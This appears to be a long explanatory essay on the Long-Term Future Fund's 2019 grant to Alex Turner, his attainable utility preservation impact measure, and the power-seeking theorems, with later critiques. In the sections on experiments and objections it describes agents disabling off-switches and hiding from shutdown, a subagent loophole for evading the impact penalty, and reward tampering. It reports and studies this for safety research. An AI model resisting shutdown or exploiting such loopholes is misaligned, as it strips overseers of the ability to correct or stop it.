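# The Long-Term Future Fund's 2019 grant to Alex Turner and how it turned out

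## Why the fund made the grant

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) makes mostly small grants for work meant to improve the long-term future, much of it on the safety of artificial intelligence. It is one of EA Funds' pooled donation funds, which the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) ran in 2019. CEA is a charity in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out, by evidence and argument, how to do the most good. In spring 2019 the fund gave $30,000 to Alex Turner, a computer science PhD student at Oregon State University, for research on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that pursue what people actually want from them. Turner later became known for attainable utility preservation (AUP), a way of penalising an AI agent for its side effects, and for theorems on when an agent's best strategy is to gain power. The fund manager who argued for the grant in 2019 was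 much less sure of the research than the grant's current reputation as a success suggests.

### The April 2019 round

In a reminder to applicants, *Long Term Future Fund application is closing this Friday*, the fund said it hoped to hear from individuals and small teams who were starting a project or who needed between $10,000 and about $100,000, sums that existing grantmakers were unlikely to bother with. A doctoral student who wanted a few months away from teaching fitted that description well.

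For the first round of 2019 the managers took applications for about a month, then reopened the form for two more weeks after an unexpected donation of about $715,000. Almost 100 people and organisations applied. The managers recommended 23 grants worth $923,150, and CEA checked each one for legal and charitable fit. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) report, 21 grantees received $875,150, and private donors paid for the other two projects. Turner received about 3.4 per cent of the $875,150, and five other grantees received the same amount as he did. The official payout date is 21 March 2019. However, in the forum version of the report, posted in April (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019), the managers still described every grant as a recommendation awaiting CEA's checks, so the March date may be a bookkeeping date.

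Five people had votes: Oliver Habryka, Helen Toner, Matt Wage, Matt Fallshaw and Alex Zhu. Habryka described the procedure in the comments under the fund's post. Each member scored each application from −5 to +5, mostly independently, and abstained if they had a conflict of interest. The group then discussed by video every application with at least one supporter, contacted referees, interviewed some applicants and revised the scores. Nearly every grant that survived had two fairly strong supporters and a combined score above 3. Some members disliked the result, and Habryka agreed that it favoured projects everyone found vaguely good over projects anyone was excited about. Late in the month, they therefore tried a second method. Each member proposed how to spend 15 per cent of the budget, mostly at their own discretion unless a colleague vetoed a choice, and how to spend a further 45 per cent.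 The group added up the proposals for the 45 per cent across members until the money ran out. The fund used this method, which added one grant to the earlier list and dropped one. Habryka did not publish scores for individual grants, so Turner's place in the ranking is unknown.

The committee member most excited about a grant usually wrote the public reasons for it, if they had time. Habryka wrote the reasons for Turner's grant, so the reservations below very likely come from its strongest supporter on the committee. Habryka told another applicant in the same thread that his write-ups summarised only his own thinking, which was a fraction of the fund's total assessment. The other four members published nothing on Turner.

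### What Turner proposed

Turner was in the third year of his doctorate and already supported himself through a graduate teaching assistantship. He asked for one or more terms of funding, starting with the spring term on 1 April, so that he could spend more time on alignment.

He meant his project, "Limited Agent Foundations", to become his thesis. Its two themes, mild optimization and corrigibility, came from the research agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory. *Mild optimization* is the problem of designing an AI system that pursues a goal well enough and then stops, rather than maximizing it whatever the consequences. A *corrigible* system lets its operators correct it, change its goal or switch it off, and does not work against them when they try. If the designers have specified the goal badly, a mild or corrigible system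 should do less harm than one that pursues the bad goal as far as it can.

Turner's evidence that he could contribute was his work in the summer of 2018 on an impact measure, a formula for how much an action changes things, which a designer can use to penalise large side effects. He used the field's stock example of an AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips and which might turn everything in reach into them. With the right limit on its impact, he wrote, such a system "would only make a few thousand paperclips". His formula, AUP, penalises an agent for changing its ability to achieve a set of other goals. He told the fund that AUP went a long way towards defining impact and limiting it. He also said he wanted to publish and to lay groundwork on several alignment sub-problems, so the application did not tie him to AUP. The fund's terms were also loose, since a grantee had to spend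 the money on the proposed project "in some fashion" and within CEA's legal limits.

Turner's research, before and after the grant, uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a higher score. The *agent* is whatever chooses the actions, such as a robot vacuum cleaner. A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, such as where the vacuum is and which tiles are dirty. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state, perhaps 1 when the floor is clean and 0 when it is not. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every state. Rewards arrive over many steps, and the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later ones when they are added up. The total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 that is two steps away counts for 8.1 now. The closer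 γ is to 1, the more the distant future counts. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) consists of the states, the actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, the reward function and the discount factor. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. An *optimal policy* earns the highest expected discounted total.

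### Habryka's reasons

Habryka liked the way Turner worked. Turner had taught himself the mathematics he thought alignment needed and had shared his progress publicly on LessWrong, a discussion forum that Habryka helped run. He reviewed a series of textbooks there, including *Naive Set Theory*, *Linear Algebra Done Right* and Terence Tao's *Analysis I*, and asked readers what he should study next. Habryka wrote in the fund's report that he would want many other people to enter the field this way.

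Habryka put weight on how early Turner began developing his own ideas, which many students who diligently read textbooks never do. Turner had started on his own solutions to important sub-problems long before he had covered the background that people usually cite as the foundation of alignment research. Habryka said the difficulty of the subject had not intimidated Turner.

Turner also wrote the ideas up clearly and asked for criticism early. Within a short time he had made what Habryka called novel contributions to an interesting sub-field, and he had recently collaborated on impact measures with the AI safety team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. AUP supports the case for the grant only as evidence about Turner. The original idea existed before the fund paid anything, so it was not a result of the grant.

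Habryka's other comments in the thread help explain why this public record mattered so much. He estimated that a manager who knew an applicant only from the form needed at least five more hours, and often ten, for interviews and references. Without that work, he expected the average grant to do net harm. The committee had about a month, and its members had other jobs. When he turned down a promising plan, it was often because he could not judge the applicant in the time he had. He had never dealt directly with about six of the 14 grantees he wrote up, and for those he relied on referrals and on how they had argued in public. A busy funder could read Turner's posts and see months of his thinking, including his mistakes.

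In the same round, Alex Zhu recommended $30,000 each for Nikhil Kunapuli, Anand Srinivasan and David Girardo, who were all doing independent conceptual work on AI safety. For each, he said that the research directions were promising and that he learned a lot about AI safety whenever they talked. Those may have been good reasons, but donors had no way to check a private conversation, whereas they could read Turner's writing.

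### Backing a researcher while doubting the research

Habryka was nonetheless skeptical of the project itself. He thought work on impact measures was "very unlikely to result in much concrete progress" on what he saw as the core problems of alignment, and said that various other researchers agreed. He asked readers to take the grant as an endorsement of Turner's process rather than his research direction.

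There is a respectable argument for funding someone on those terms, because habits of work last much longer than a research direction, which may last only a year or two. If Turner was quick, original and open to criticism, he could be expected to notice when an idea was no longer productive and move to a better one, and the fund would have helped a good researcher when doing so cost little. Habryka reasoned in a similar way about MIRI in the same report. He expected the value of projects and people to vary enormously and had a lot of trouble telling in advance which projects would be exceptional, but he thought that much of an organisation's value came from things that stay constant, such as its core staff and general philosophy. He also hoped the grant would set an example, which it could do even if impact measures came to nothing. He called Turner's approach "a great example for others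 to follow" and wanted the fund to support more people who tried it.

Turner's way of working was the reason to fund him, but Habryka said it was not enough by itself. He would not have recommended the grant, or at least not one of this size, without the endorsement of other alignment researchers who were excited about impact measures. Otherwise he would have worried about drawing attention away from better approaches and diluting the field with what seemed to him "somewhat dubious philosophical assumptions". That worry was the main reason not to fund Turner, and his strengths made it more serious, because a clear, energetic writer who is mistaken will draw more people into his approach than an obscure one.

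Habryka said that he did not spend enough time on the field to put much weight on his own view in this case, and that he was mostly deferring to researchers he trusted, "a number of whom" had reviewed Turner's work favourably. He did not name them, say how many there were, give their reasons, or say whether any of them had worked with Turner, as people at DeepMind had. Zhu, by contrast, named the MIRI researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen as someone who had recommended Girardo. When another applicant came with a referral from the economist Tyler Cowen, Habryka counted it in the applicant's favour but gave it less weight because he did not know how freely Cowen handed out referrals. Outsiders cannot make the same adjustment for Turner's supporters because they do not know who those supporters were.

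The experts Habryka consulted also disagreed. Some shared his doubts and others did not, and he went with the favourable ones. That seems defensible for a $30,000 grant, because if several competent people see promise in a line of work, funding a few terms of it is a cheap way to find out more. But the endorsements showed only that informed people disagreed. Turner later moved some way towards the doubters. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, he argued that even if a limit on impact worked, developers could still loosen it, and competition would push them to loosen it too far. He also thought the approach did not address inner alignment, the question of whether a trained system ends up pursuing the objective its designers trained it on.

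### What readers made of it

The forum post drew more than 180 comments, many of them hostile, but none discussed Turner's grant. Commenters argued about $28,000 for printed copies of a Harry Potter fan fiction for mathematics olympiad contestants, $150,000 for the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, and $20,000 for a former employee of the Center who had burned out there and wanted to help others avoid burnout. One commenter went through the thread and counted four grants, worth $138,000, about which several people had unresolved concerns, and Turner's was not among them. Another commenter's list of about a dozen recipients whose funding looked like poor value also left him out. This is weak evidence of approval, because a modest stipend for a doctoral student gives people little to object to and few readers could have judged an impact measure. The only published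 criticism of the grant in that discussion was Habryka's own.

Someone asked what success would look like for each grant. Habryka replied that the managers didn't have time to follow up properly and that he expected to look back at a grant when the recipient applied for another. Zhu had said that MIRI researchers would assess the quality of his three grantees' work, but nobody set a similar test for Turner.

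Turner's public record came up a few months later, in the forum discussion of the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) round, which paid $415,697 to 13 grantees. A commenter could find little or no online presence for most of the independent AI safety researchers funded in the April and August rounds. Turner and David Manheim were the only exceptions. The commenter would have expected the fund to support people who wrote good posts on LessWrong, named five of them, and asked whether they weren't applying or whether the fund managers preferred people they met offline.

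Habryka answered that it was mostly the former, with perhaps some disagreement about which online contributions are a sign of competence. He said he was usually excited when an active contributor applied, and that some of the other grants had come out of Zhu's networking. One of the five wrote that he had applied once, without much effort, and that the fund had turned him down. Jan Kulveit, another commenter, was less impressed by public records. He said that most alignment researchers hardly posted on LessWrong, and that the people one met at private retreats or at institutes such as MIRI were better on average than those who did post there. He also suspected that Habryka was strongly biased towards people who liked to take part in LessWrong. If Kulveit was right, Turner had an advantage with Habryka over equally able students who posted less.

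## Attainable utility preservation: the method and its tests

An agent that earns reward only for its task has no reason to leave the rest of the world alone. Suppose a robot scores 1 for reaching the far side of a room and 0 otherwise, and a vase stands in its path. If later rewards count for less, the optimal policy is to go straight through the vase. The designer could subtract points for broken vases, scratched floors and spilled paint, but could never list every kind of damage. AI safety researchers call this the side-effect problem, and an impact measure is an attempt to solve it without such a list.

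Early impact measures mostly tracked the physical state of the world. In 2017 Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed limiting how far an agent changes the world's features, and Turner's own first attempt, in early 2018, tracked changes in the identity of objects. He then decided that this was the wrong thing to measure. A bomb in an empty desert, for example, moves a lot of matter, but nobody minds. He set out the argument in *Reframing Impact* (2019), a long illustrated series of forum posts published under the name TurnTrout. In one of his thought experiments, a $20,000 bonus would feel just as important to someone with no idea what anything is made of. On his account, an event has an impact on an agent when it changes the agent's ability to get what it wants, which he called its attainable utility.

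AUP does not fully match this idea, because it measures the machine's abilities, whereas the vase's owner cares about her own. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised this with Turner in 2021. Turner replied that it is much easier to write down what a robot can do than what a person can do. He added that if people can still correct the robot, and the robot can still do what they really wanted, there is a limit to how much they can lose. The method therefore assumes that people have some control over the agent.

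### The formula

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, treated reward design as a repeated game in which the designers write a reward function, the agent optimises it, and the designers correct the mistakes they notice. A mistake is tolerable if the agent can still do well under the corrected function. Nobody knows that function in advance, so the agent should keep its ability to optimise many different functions, in the hope that it can then optimise the right one too.

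The *Q-value* Q(s, a) is the discounted total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. The designer supplies a set of *auxiliary reward functions*, whose Q-values are written Q₁, Q₂ and so on. In the first experiments, each function assigned a random reward between 0 and 1 to every state. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing.

PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

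SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

The penalty adds up how much an action changes the agent's prospects on each auxiliary goal, compared with doing nothing. Increases count as well as decreases. Otherwise an agent about to be shut down could hide from its operators without penalty, since staying switched on improves its prospects on nearly every goal. The scaling term keeps the penalty from doubling when every auxiliary reward is doubled, since the units of reward are arbitrary. The weight λ loosely reflects how much the designers suspect that R is wrong.

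In this example, an agent stands next to a crate, with its goal on the other side. The numbers are invented except λ = 0.67, the default in the experiments. The direct route takes four moves, one of which pushes the crate permanently into a corner, and the detour takes six. The Q-values of three auxiliary goals are 8, 7 and 5 for doing nothing, so SCALE is 20. For the push they are 9, 2 and 1, so PENALTY is 1 + 5 + 4 = 10, which reduces the agent's reward by 0.67 × 10/20 = 0.335. An ordinary step shifts the Q-values by only 0.4 in total and reduces the reward by about 0.013. Reaching the goal ends the episode and reduces every auxiliary Q-value to zero, so PENALTY equals SCALE and the agent's net reward for that move is 1 − 0.67 = 0.33. If we ignore discounting and use the same deduction for every ordinary step, the direct route totals about −0.03, which is worse than standing still, and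 the detour about 0.26. The agent therefore walks around the crate, although nothing in its reward refers to crates. With λ above 1, reaching the goal would give a negative net reward, and in the experiments such agents never finished the task.

### Five gridworlds

Turner and his co-authors tested AUP in five small grids. In Options the agent can wedge a crate in a corner, as above. In Damage it can bump into a person pacing back and forth. In Correction it can disable an off-switch before the episode ends. In Offset it earns its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, but could then put the vase back to break. In Interference it can block a pallet on its way to a person. An agent passes if it gets the best available outcome without causing the side effect.

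| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP without a model of the world | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, compared with never having acted | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, penalising decreases only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
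| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

Relative reachability, a rival measure from DeepMind, penalises an agent for losing access to states it could otherwise have reached. It failed Correction for the same reason as the decreases-only version of AUP: disabling an off-switch takes no options away from the agent. Both agents that failed Offset compared the present with a world in which they had never acted. In that world the vase is broken, so they were penalised for an intact vase until they put it back. Full AUP uses a *stepwise* baseline, which is what would happen if the agent did nothing from the current moment on. Full AUP also needs a model to look several steps ahead. The version without a model compared a single action with a single pause. The agent isn't switched off after one pause, so disabling the switch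 looked almost harmless.

Only full AUP passed all five tests, but this is weaker support for attainable utility than it looks. Turner and colleagues introduced the Correction test themselves, gave full AUP a perfect model, and expected that relative reachability would also pass all five if it used their baseline and absolute value. It was more surprising that five random auxiliary goals were enough to protect the crate in Options. If an agent's ability to achieve different goals were unrelated, the designer would have to draw a huge number of random goals before finding one that protected the crate. Turner told AXRP that in 2019 he had no formal explanation for why so few were enough, and that looking for one led him to his work on power.

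### SafeLife

An environment with a few dozen states is very small, and Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley wrote in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) that AUP needed further research before anyone could apply it to large, changing environments. Their test suite builds on Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die according to how many live neighbours they have. An agent moves through the grid and earns reward for creating grey cells in marked areas ("append" tasks) or removing red ones ("prune" tasks). The reward doesn't depend on the fragile green patterns nearby. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent.

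In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli applied the method to a game with billions of states, too many for an agent to learn Q-values for a reward that is random in every state. They let the agent act at random for 100,000 steps and trained an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, to reduce each view of the game to one number. They used this number as the only auxiliary reward, though they had not designed it to mean anything. The agent spent a million steps learning Q-values for that reward, then about four million training on the task with the penalty applied.

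Turner and his co-authors compared AUP with PPO and DQN, two standard learning algorithms without a penalty, and with "Naive", which is PPO with a penalty for every cell that differs from its starting value. The table gives each score as a percentage of PPO's.

| Task | AUP's side effects | AUP's reward | Naive compared with AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | 28% | above PPO's | also few side effects, less reward |
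| prune-still-easy | about 75% | similar to PPO's | far fewer side effects, less reward |
| append-still | 63% | below PPO's | fewer side effects, less reward |
| append-spawn | 39% | 111% | usually no reward at all |

Naive did well on side effects in the first three tasks because nothing there changes much on its own, so distance from the starting state is close to what the score measures. Append-spawn, where new yellow cells keep appearing at random, is a better test of AUP, which was clearly the best method there. A fifth agent used a random projection of the screen in place of the autoencoder. It cut side effects by 48 per cent on append-spawn but did little on most of the other tasks, so the choice of auxiliary reward evidently matters.

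The experiments had limits. In the main comparison, Turner and colleagues tested the agents on the same levels they had trained on, usually eight at a time, and the results varied with the set of levels. Four or eight auxiliary rewards worked worse than one, the opposite of the gridworld result, and the team could not explain why.

### Objections and replies

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) illustrates a flaw in the stepwise baseline. An agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and unless it closes the door, the wind will knock over a vase. Once the door is open, the vase breaks by default, so the agent gains nothing by preventing it. The agent can even be penalized for closing the door, because that changes what would have happened. The paper recommends comparing with a world in which the agent had never acted, but that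 comparison caused the failures in Offset. Filan gave Turner a grimmer version, in which an agent cures cancer and then kills as many people as cancer would have. Turner had no clean answer. He considered treating human reactions differently from the wind, or means differently from ends, but suspected that an agent could exploit edge cases in either rule.

Doing nothing may also be dangerous. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, pointed out that a self-driving car on a highway will probably crash if it does nothing. They also noted that in a chaotic environment almost any action changes almost everything. The agent then either does nothing or has such a small λ that the penalty no longer prevents real harm. This problem gets worse as the agent gets better at predicting consequences.

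They objected to the auxiliary goals on the grounds that a penalty on the size of a change takes no account of whether the change is bad. In their example, a chemical plant that pays for each kilogram of waste will choose a little toxic waste over a lot of harmless waste. Well-chosen auxiliary goals could fix this, but choosing them well requires writing down what people care about, which was the original problem. Turner thought that goals in the same format as the main reward would generally be good enough, and the SafeLife results give this some support. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) later gave a justification for the general approach. If an agent will learn its true objective only later, its best policy trades off present reward against its ability to carry out a range of future tasks, though somebody still has to choose that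 range.

In February 2020, Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* described a loophole in AUP. The agent builds a second robot and programs it to do nothing for two turns, then whatever it likes. During construction the first agent's prospects on the auxiliary goal don't change, so it incurs no penalty. After that the first agent does nothing, which by definition incurs no penalty either, while the second robot acts. The general problem is that AUP measures what the agent could do in future, and an agent can lower that figure by restricting its own future actions.

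Turner replied within days with a new formula for highly capable agents. He dropped the auxiliary goals and penalised the agent only for becoming better able to achieve its *main* goal, reasoning that agents seek power for the sake of their own goals. Armstrong answered that the trick still worked. The agent can finish the second robot on time and have it wait a turn, or pause and finish it a turn late. The agent's prospects are the same either way, so the comparison with doing nothing shows no gain. Turner largely agreed, but pointed out that earlier "fatal" problems with AUP had proved fixable. When he finished the sequence, he gave a 65 per cent chance that some version of AUP solves side effects for a very wide class of real-world tasks, for agents less capable than humans, and only a 25 per cent chance that there is a simple formula that averts catastrophe.

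Turner also had a procedure for setting λ, which was to start high and lower it until the agent does something useful. This is safe if a catastrophic plan incurs a much larger penalty than a useful one, perhaps ten times larger. Lindner and colleagues doubted that designers could rely on such a margin, because the useful range of λ may be so narrow that lowering it by one step takes the agent from doing nothing to causing harm. I think it is safer to assume they are right until someone measures the margin in a realistic setting.

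### Language-model agents

Little work applies AUP to the language-model agents people now use. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) still described impact measures as limited to fairly simple environments such as gridworlds, largely because they require the agent to observe the full state. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) extended AUP to agents that observe only part of the state and made it one of five ranked objectives for an AI assistant. His results are proofs, not tests on agents.

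The closest application is *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), which replaces the Q-values with scores from smaller overseer models and adjusts λ after each outcome. In a text adventure, this method cut a language model's rate of ethical violations from 21.5 to 12.7 per cent with no loss of reward. Its penalty has the same form as AUP's but measures the overseers' judgements instead of the agent's abilities.

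Other researchers approach side effects differently. *HarvestBench* (2026) cites AUP as background and tests whether a model will give up resources to avoid killing animals. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes simulated tools that expose risky actions, limits on permissions, blocks on actions that are hard to reverse, and labels that mark a tool as read-only or destructive. With such a label, a person specifies whether a tool is destructive, something AUP was supposed to work out.

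By October 2024, Turner looked back on this research with affection but had lost much of his confidence in it. He had expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most tasks, to take longer and to come through robotics and agents trained by trial and error. Language models made his old use cases seem quaint to him. He thought a robot running on one was unlikely to take "clean the room" so literally that it smashed the vases to save time, though it might break them by accident. He wrote that the work had not yet mattered for AGI. He could still imagine using AUP to train an agent to check with its user before doing anything drastic, but just asking the agent to do that might be enough.

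## The power-seeking theorems and what they show

AUP worked in experiments with only a few random goals, which suggested that goals with nothing obvious in common still depend on many of the same abilities. For example, an agent trapped in a corner will do badly at almost any goal.

AI safety researchers knew an informal version of this idea as *instrumental convergence*. Bostrom (2012) argued that sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones, because some steps help with almost any goal. A robot can't fetch coffee or make paperclips once it is switched off, so staying on helps with both. Money, information and computing power are useful in the same way. If Bostrom was right, an AI system could have a reason to resist shutdown even if nobody had given it survival as a goal. Critics replied that this worry projects human instincts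 onto machines.

When Turner began this work in autumn 2019, he knew of only one attempt to prove the claim. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares had used a toy model of an agent moving resources between regions. Turner thought he could prove the claim for small MDPs. The work took about two years. The LTFF made a further grant for it in September 2020, and the acknowledgements list the LTFF among the funders.

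### A definition of power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, treated power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the paper in 2021. Its measure is:

POWER_D(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's state, γ is the discount factor, and D is a probability distribution over reward functions, representing the goals the agent might have. V*_R(s, γ), the *optimal value*, is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy earns from s onwards under the reward function R. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can't influence because it is already there. E is the average over the reward functions in D. The fraction (1 − γ)/γ turns the discounted total into an average reward per step. Without it, the totals would grow without limit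 as γ approached 1.

Suppose that under D, each state's reward is independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A dead end then has a POWER of 1/2, because the agent collects the same reward forever and that reward averages 1/2. A state where the agent can choose between two states and stay in the better one has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. With three states to choose from, the POWER is 3/4.

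These figures depend on D. If D contains only a reward function that is 1 in the dead end and 0 elsewhere, no state has more POWER than the dead end. A general theorem therefore needs a way to compare states without fixing the agent's goals in advance.

### The symmetry argument

Turner and his co-authors found one by counting rearrangements of rewards. In a simple example, an agent chooses once between left and right. Left leads to a single end state, A. Right leads to a junction, from which the agent can go to B, C or D. The agent stays forever in whichever end state it reaches and cares only about its long-run average reward, so it heads for the end state with the highest reward.

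There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these end states. The agent goes left in the six where A gets the 4, and right in the other 18, where B, C or D gets it. For three quarters of these reward functions, therefore, the agent does best by keeping its options open.

The same result follows without listing all 24 cases:

1. Take any assignment that makes left optimal, such as A = 4, B = 1, C = 2, D = 3.
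2. Swap the rewards of A and B. The 4 is now at B, so right is optimal.
3. Two different starting assignments never give the same result, because repeating the swap recovers the original. Right must therefore win under at least as many assignments as left.
4. Swapping A with C, or A with D, gives two more assignments that favour right. The 4 lands in a different place each time, so none of the three results coincide, and right wins at least three times as often.

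The argument doesn't work in reverse. If D has the 4, swapping A and B leaves D with the highest number, so the agent still goes right.

The 2021 theorems use the first three steps, which guarantee only "at least as many". They cover whole futures instead of single end states by comparing the sets of *visit distributions* that the agent can bring about. A visit distribution records how often a policy visits each state, with later visits discounted. One set *contains a copy* of another if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every visit distribution in the second set into one in the first.

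| Condition | What holds for most reward functions |
|---|---|
| The futures available from state s contain a copy of those from s′ (ignoring futures that are never uniquely best). | s has at least as much POWER as s′, for every γ. |
| The futures after action a contain a copy of those after a′, and the agent can reach the states behind either action only by taking that action, or an equivalent one, now. | a is optimal at least as often as a′, for every γ. |
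| The futures after a contain a copy of those after a′, and the agent cannot return to its starting state after a′. | a leads to at least as much POWER as a′, for every γ. |
| The agent maximises average reward, one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, and neither overlaps with the remaining outcomes that could be uniquely best. | The agent ends up in the larger set at least as often. |
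| The agent maximises average reward and can reach at least two states in which it could stay for ever. | It ends up somewhere other than any given one of them at least as often as in it. |

These results hold for finite MDPs in which the agent sees the full state, rewards depend only on states, and the policy is exactly optimal. "Most" also has a special meaning here. It means that, for any reward function, at least half of the distinct rearrangements of its values across the states favour the larger side, ties aside. Each rearrangement counts once, but Turner and colleagues warned in a footnote that some may be more likely than others in practice.

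The last result in the table covers shutdown. Models of AI systems often represent being switched off as a state the agent can never leave. If the agent could settle in other states instead, most reward functions favour one of those, so their optimal policies avoid the off state. Turner and his co-authors illustrated this with Pac-Man. If the player goes left, it runs into a ghost and the game ends, while the other directions keep thousands of endings available. Most reward functions favour staying alive, though few of them resemble the game's own score.

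Seeking POWER is not always optimal. An appendix to the paper describes an environment in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with 2/3, yet the second action is twice as likely to be optimal. This can happen because POWER measures how well the agent does on average, while optimality depends on which action is best under each reward function. The theorems link the two only when their conditions hold.

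### Agents that are not optimal

Trained systems are rarely optimal, and Turner and Tadepalli (2022) dropped the assumption of optimality in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They considered any procedure that takes in a setting, such as a reward function or an arbitrary number, and gives the probability of each outcome. A procedure is *retargetable* from one set of outcomes to another if rearranging the setting reliably moves its choice from the first set to the second. If n different rearrangements do this and their results never coincide, at least n settings lead to the second set for every one that leads to the first. The fourth step of the argument above is the case n = 3.

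In their simplified Pac-Man, the possible outcomes are a ghost, a cherry and an apple, with utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. An agent that picks the best outcome avoids the ghost and survives under four of the six orders, as does one that picks the worst. An agent that picks at random survives two-thirds of the time. The result fails for a "stubborn" agent that runs into the ghost whatever the order. Reordering the utilities must therefore be able to change the agent's choice, but the agent doesn't have to choose well.

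Turner and Tadepalli applied this to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player must cross many rooms to collect items. DQN, one of the learning algorithms from the SafeLife tests, explores so poorly that no reward for items gets it out of the first room, so it can't be retargeted. An algorithm that explores three more rooms will stay put if a key is worth more than a sword, and will leave if the two values are swapped. Turner and Tadepalli speculated that better algorithms are generally more retargetable, since a useful training method can teach many different tasks, and that sufficiently advanced ones would tend to produce agents that seek power over people. The theorem supports the first claim better than the second. The paper lists cases where the results do not apply or are not worrying, including a system aligned with human interests and a procedure that can't be retargeted.

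### Turner's doubts

The critics discussed here do not dispute the proofs. They mainly object that the theorems count reward functions, while training does not pick an agent's goals evenly from among them. In the example with four end states, a designer who wants the agent to stop at A will choose one of the six assignments that favour A. The other 18 matter only if training tends to give the agent a goal the designer did not intend. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They suggested that it might be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking, but offered no theorem about how hard it would be.

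Turner had doubts before the conference took place. In September 2021 he told AXRP that maximising an objective seemed an unnatural way to produce the properties people want from an advanced AI system, and cited the power-seeking paper as a reason. In 2022, writing as TurnTrout, he went further and argued that reward is not necessarily what a trained agent pursues. If someone presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens whatever computations led to that, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. It doesn't automatically give the robot the goal of getting the button pressed. On this view, a reward function is a schedule for shaping an agent, so counting reward functions is not the same as counting the goals agents will have. He also dismissed the proofs that reinforcement learning converges on an optimal policy, because they assume far more exploration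 than is realistic, and a real robot that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

Turner limited the argument to a common family of algorithms that adjust a policy directly, without planning through a model of the world. The writer Gwern disagreed and held that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms, according to the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*. In a later post, Turner conceded that he had overlooked how much language models learn about reward before reinforcement learning starts, which gives training some reward-directed thinking to strengthen. He still thought reward functions don't represent goals in realistic settings. As evidence that models don't primarily pursue reward, he cited an Anthropic experiment in which the company's Claude model tampered with its reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

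In October 2024, Turner wrote that he felt conflicted about the two power-seeking papers. He was proud of the mathematics and of the 281 theorems in his thesis, but thought the papers wrongly treated reward as the agent's goal. He sometimes fantasized about retracting the 2021 paper because it might mislead people into thinking that optimal policies were "practically relevant" for forecasting what reinforcement learning produces. He was objecting to how people use the theorems, and reported no error in them. He had not given up on instrumental convergence either. His 2022 essay relies on it to argue that an agent that cares about clearing rubbish would avoid pressing its own reward button, since doing so might change what it cares about.

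### Thorstad's critique

The philosopher David Thorstad has made the most detailed case against using the theorems to predict catastrophe. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) sets out five challenges to Turner's model and to the earlier one by Benson-Tilsen and Soares. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) reduces these to three and adds a critique of informal arguments. The second paper is evidently a later version of the first, although Thorstad doesn't call it a revision. The two share long passages, and in a footnote to the second he offers readers a longer version that includes the critique of Benson-Tilsen and Soares.

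Both papers distinguish three claims. The weakest is that power would help with many goals, the next is that many agents will pursue it, and the strongest is that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Arguments for catastrophe depend on the strongest claim, but the theorems concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. The 2021 paper only conjectures that optimal agents would accumulate resources to the detriment of others. Thorstad is right that this step, which matters most for forecasting, has no proof.

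His second challenge replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough to contain a copy of everything the agent could do outside, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going in. Either this gives designers an easy way to make agents harmless, or a sensible agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much alike and would not go in just because there are many of them. In the second case, counting states is a poor guide to behaviour.

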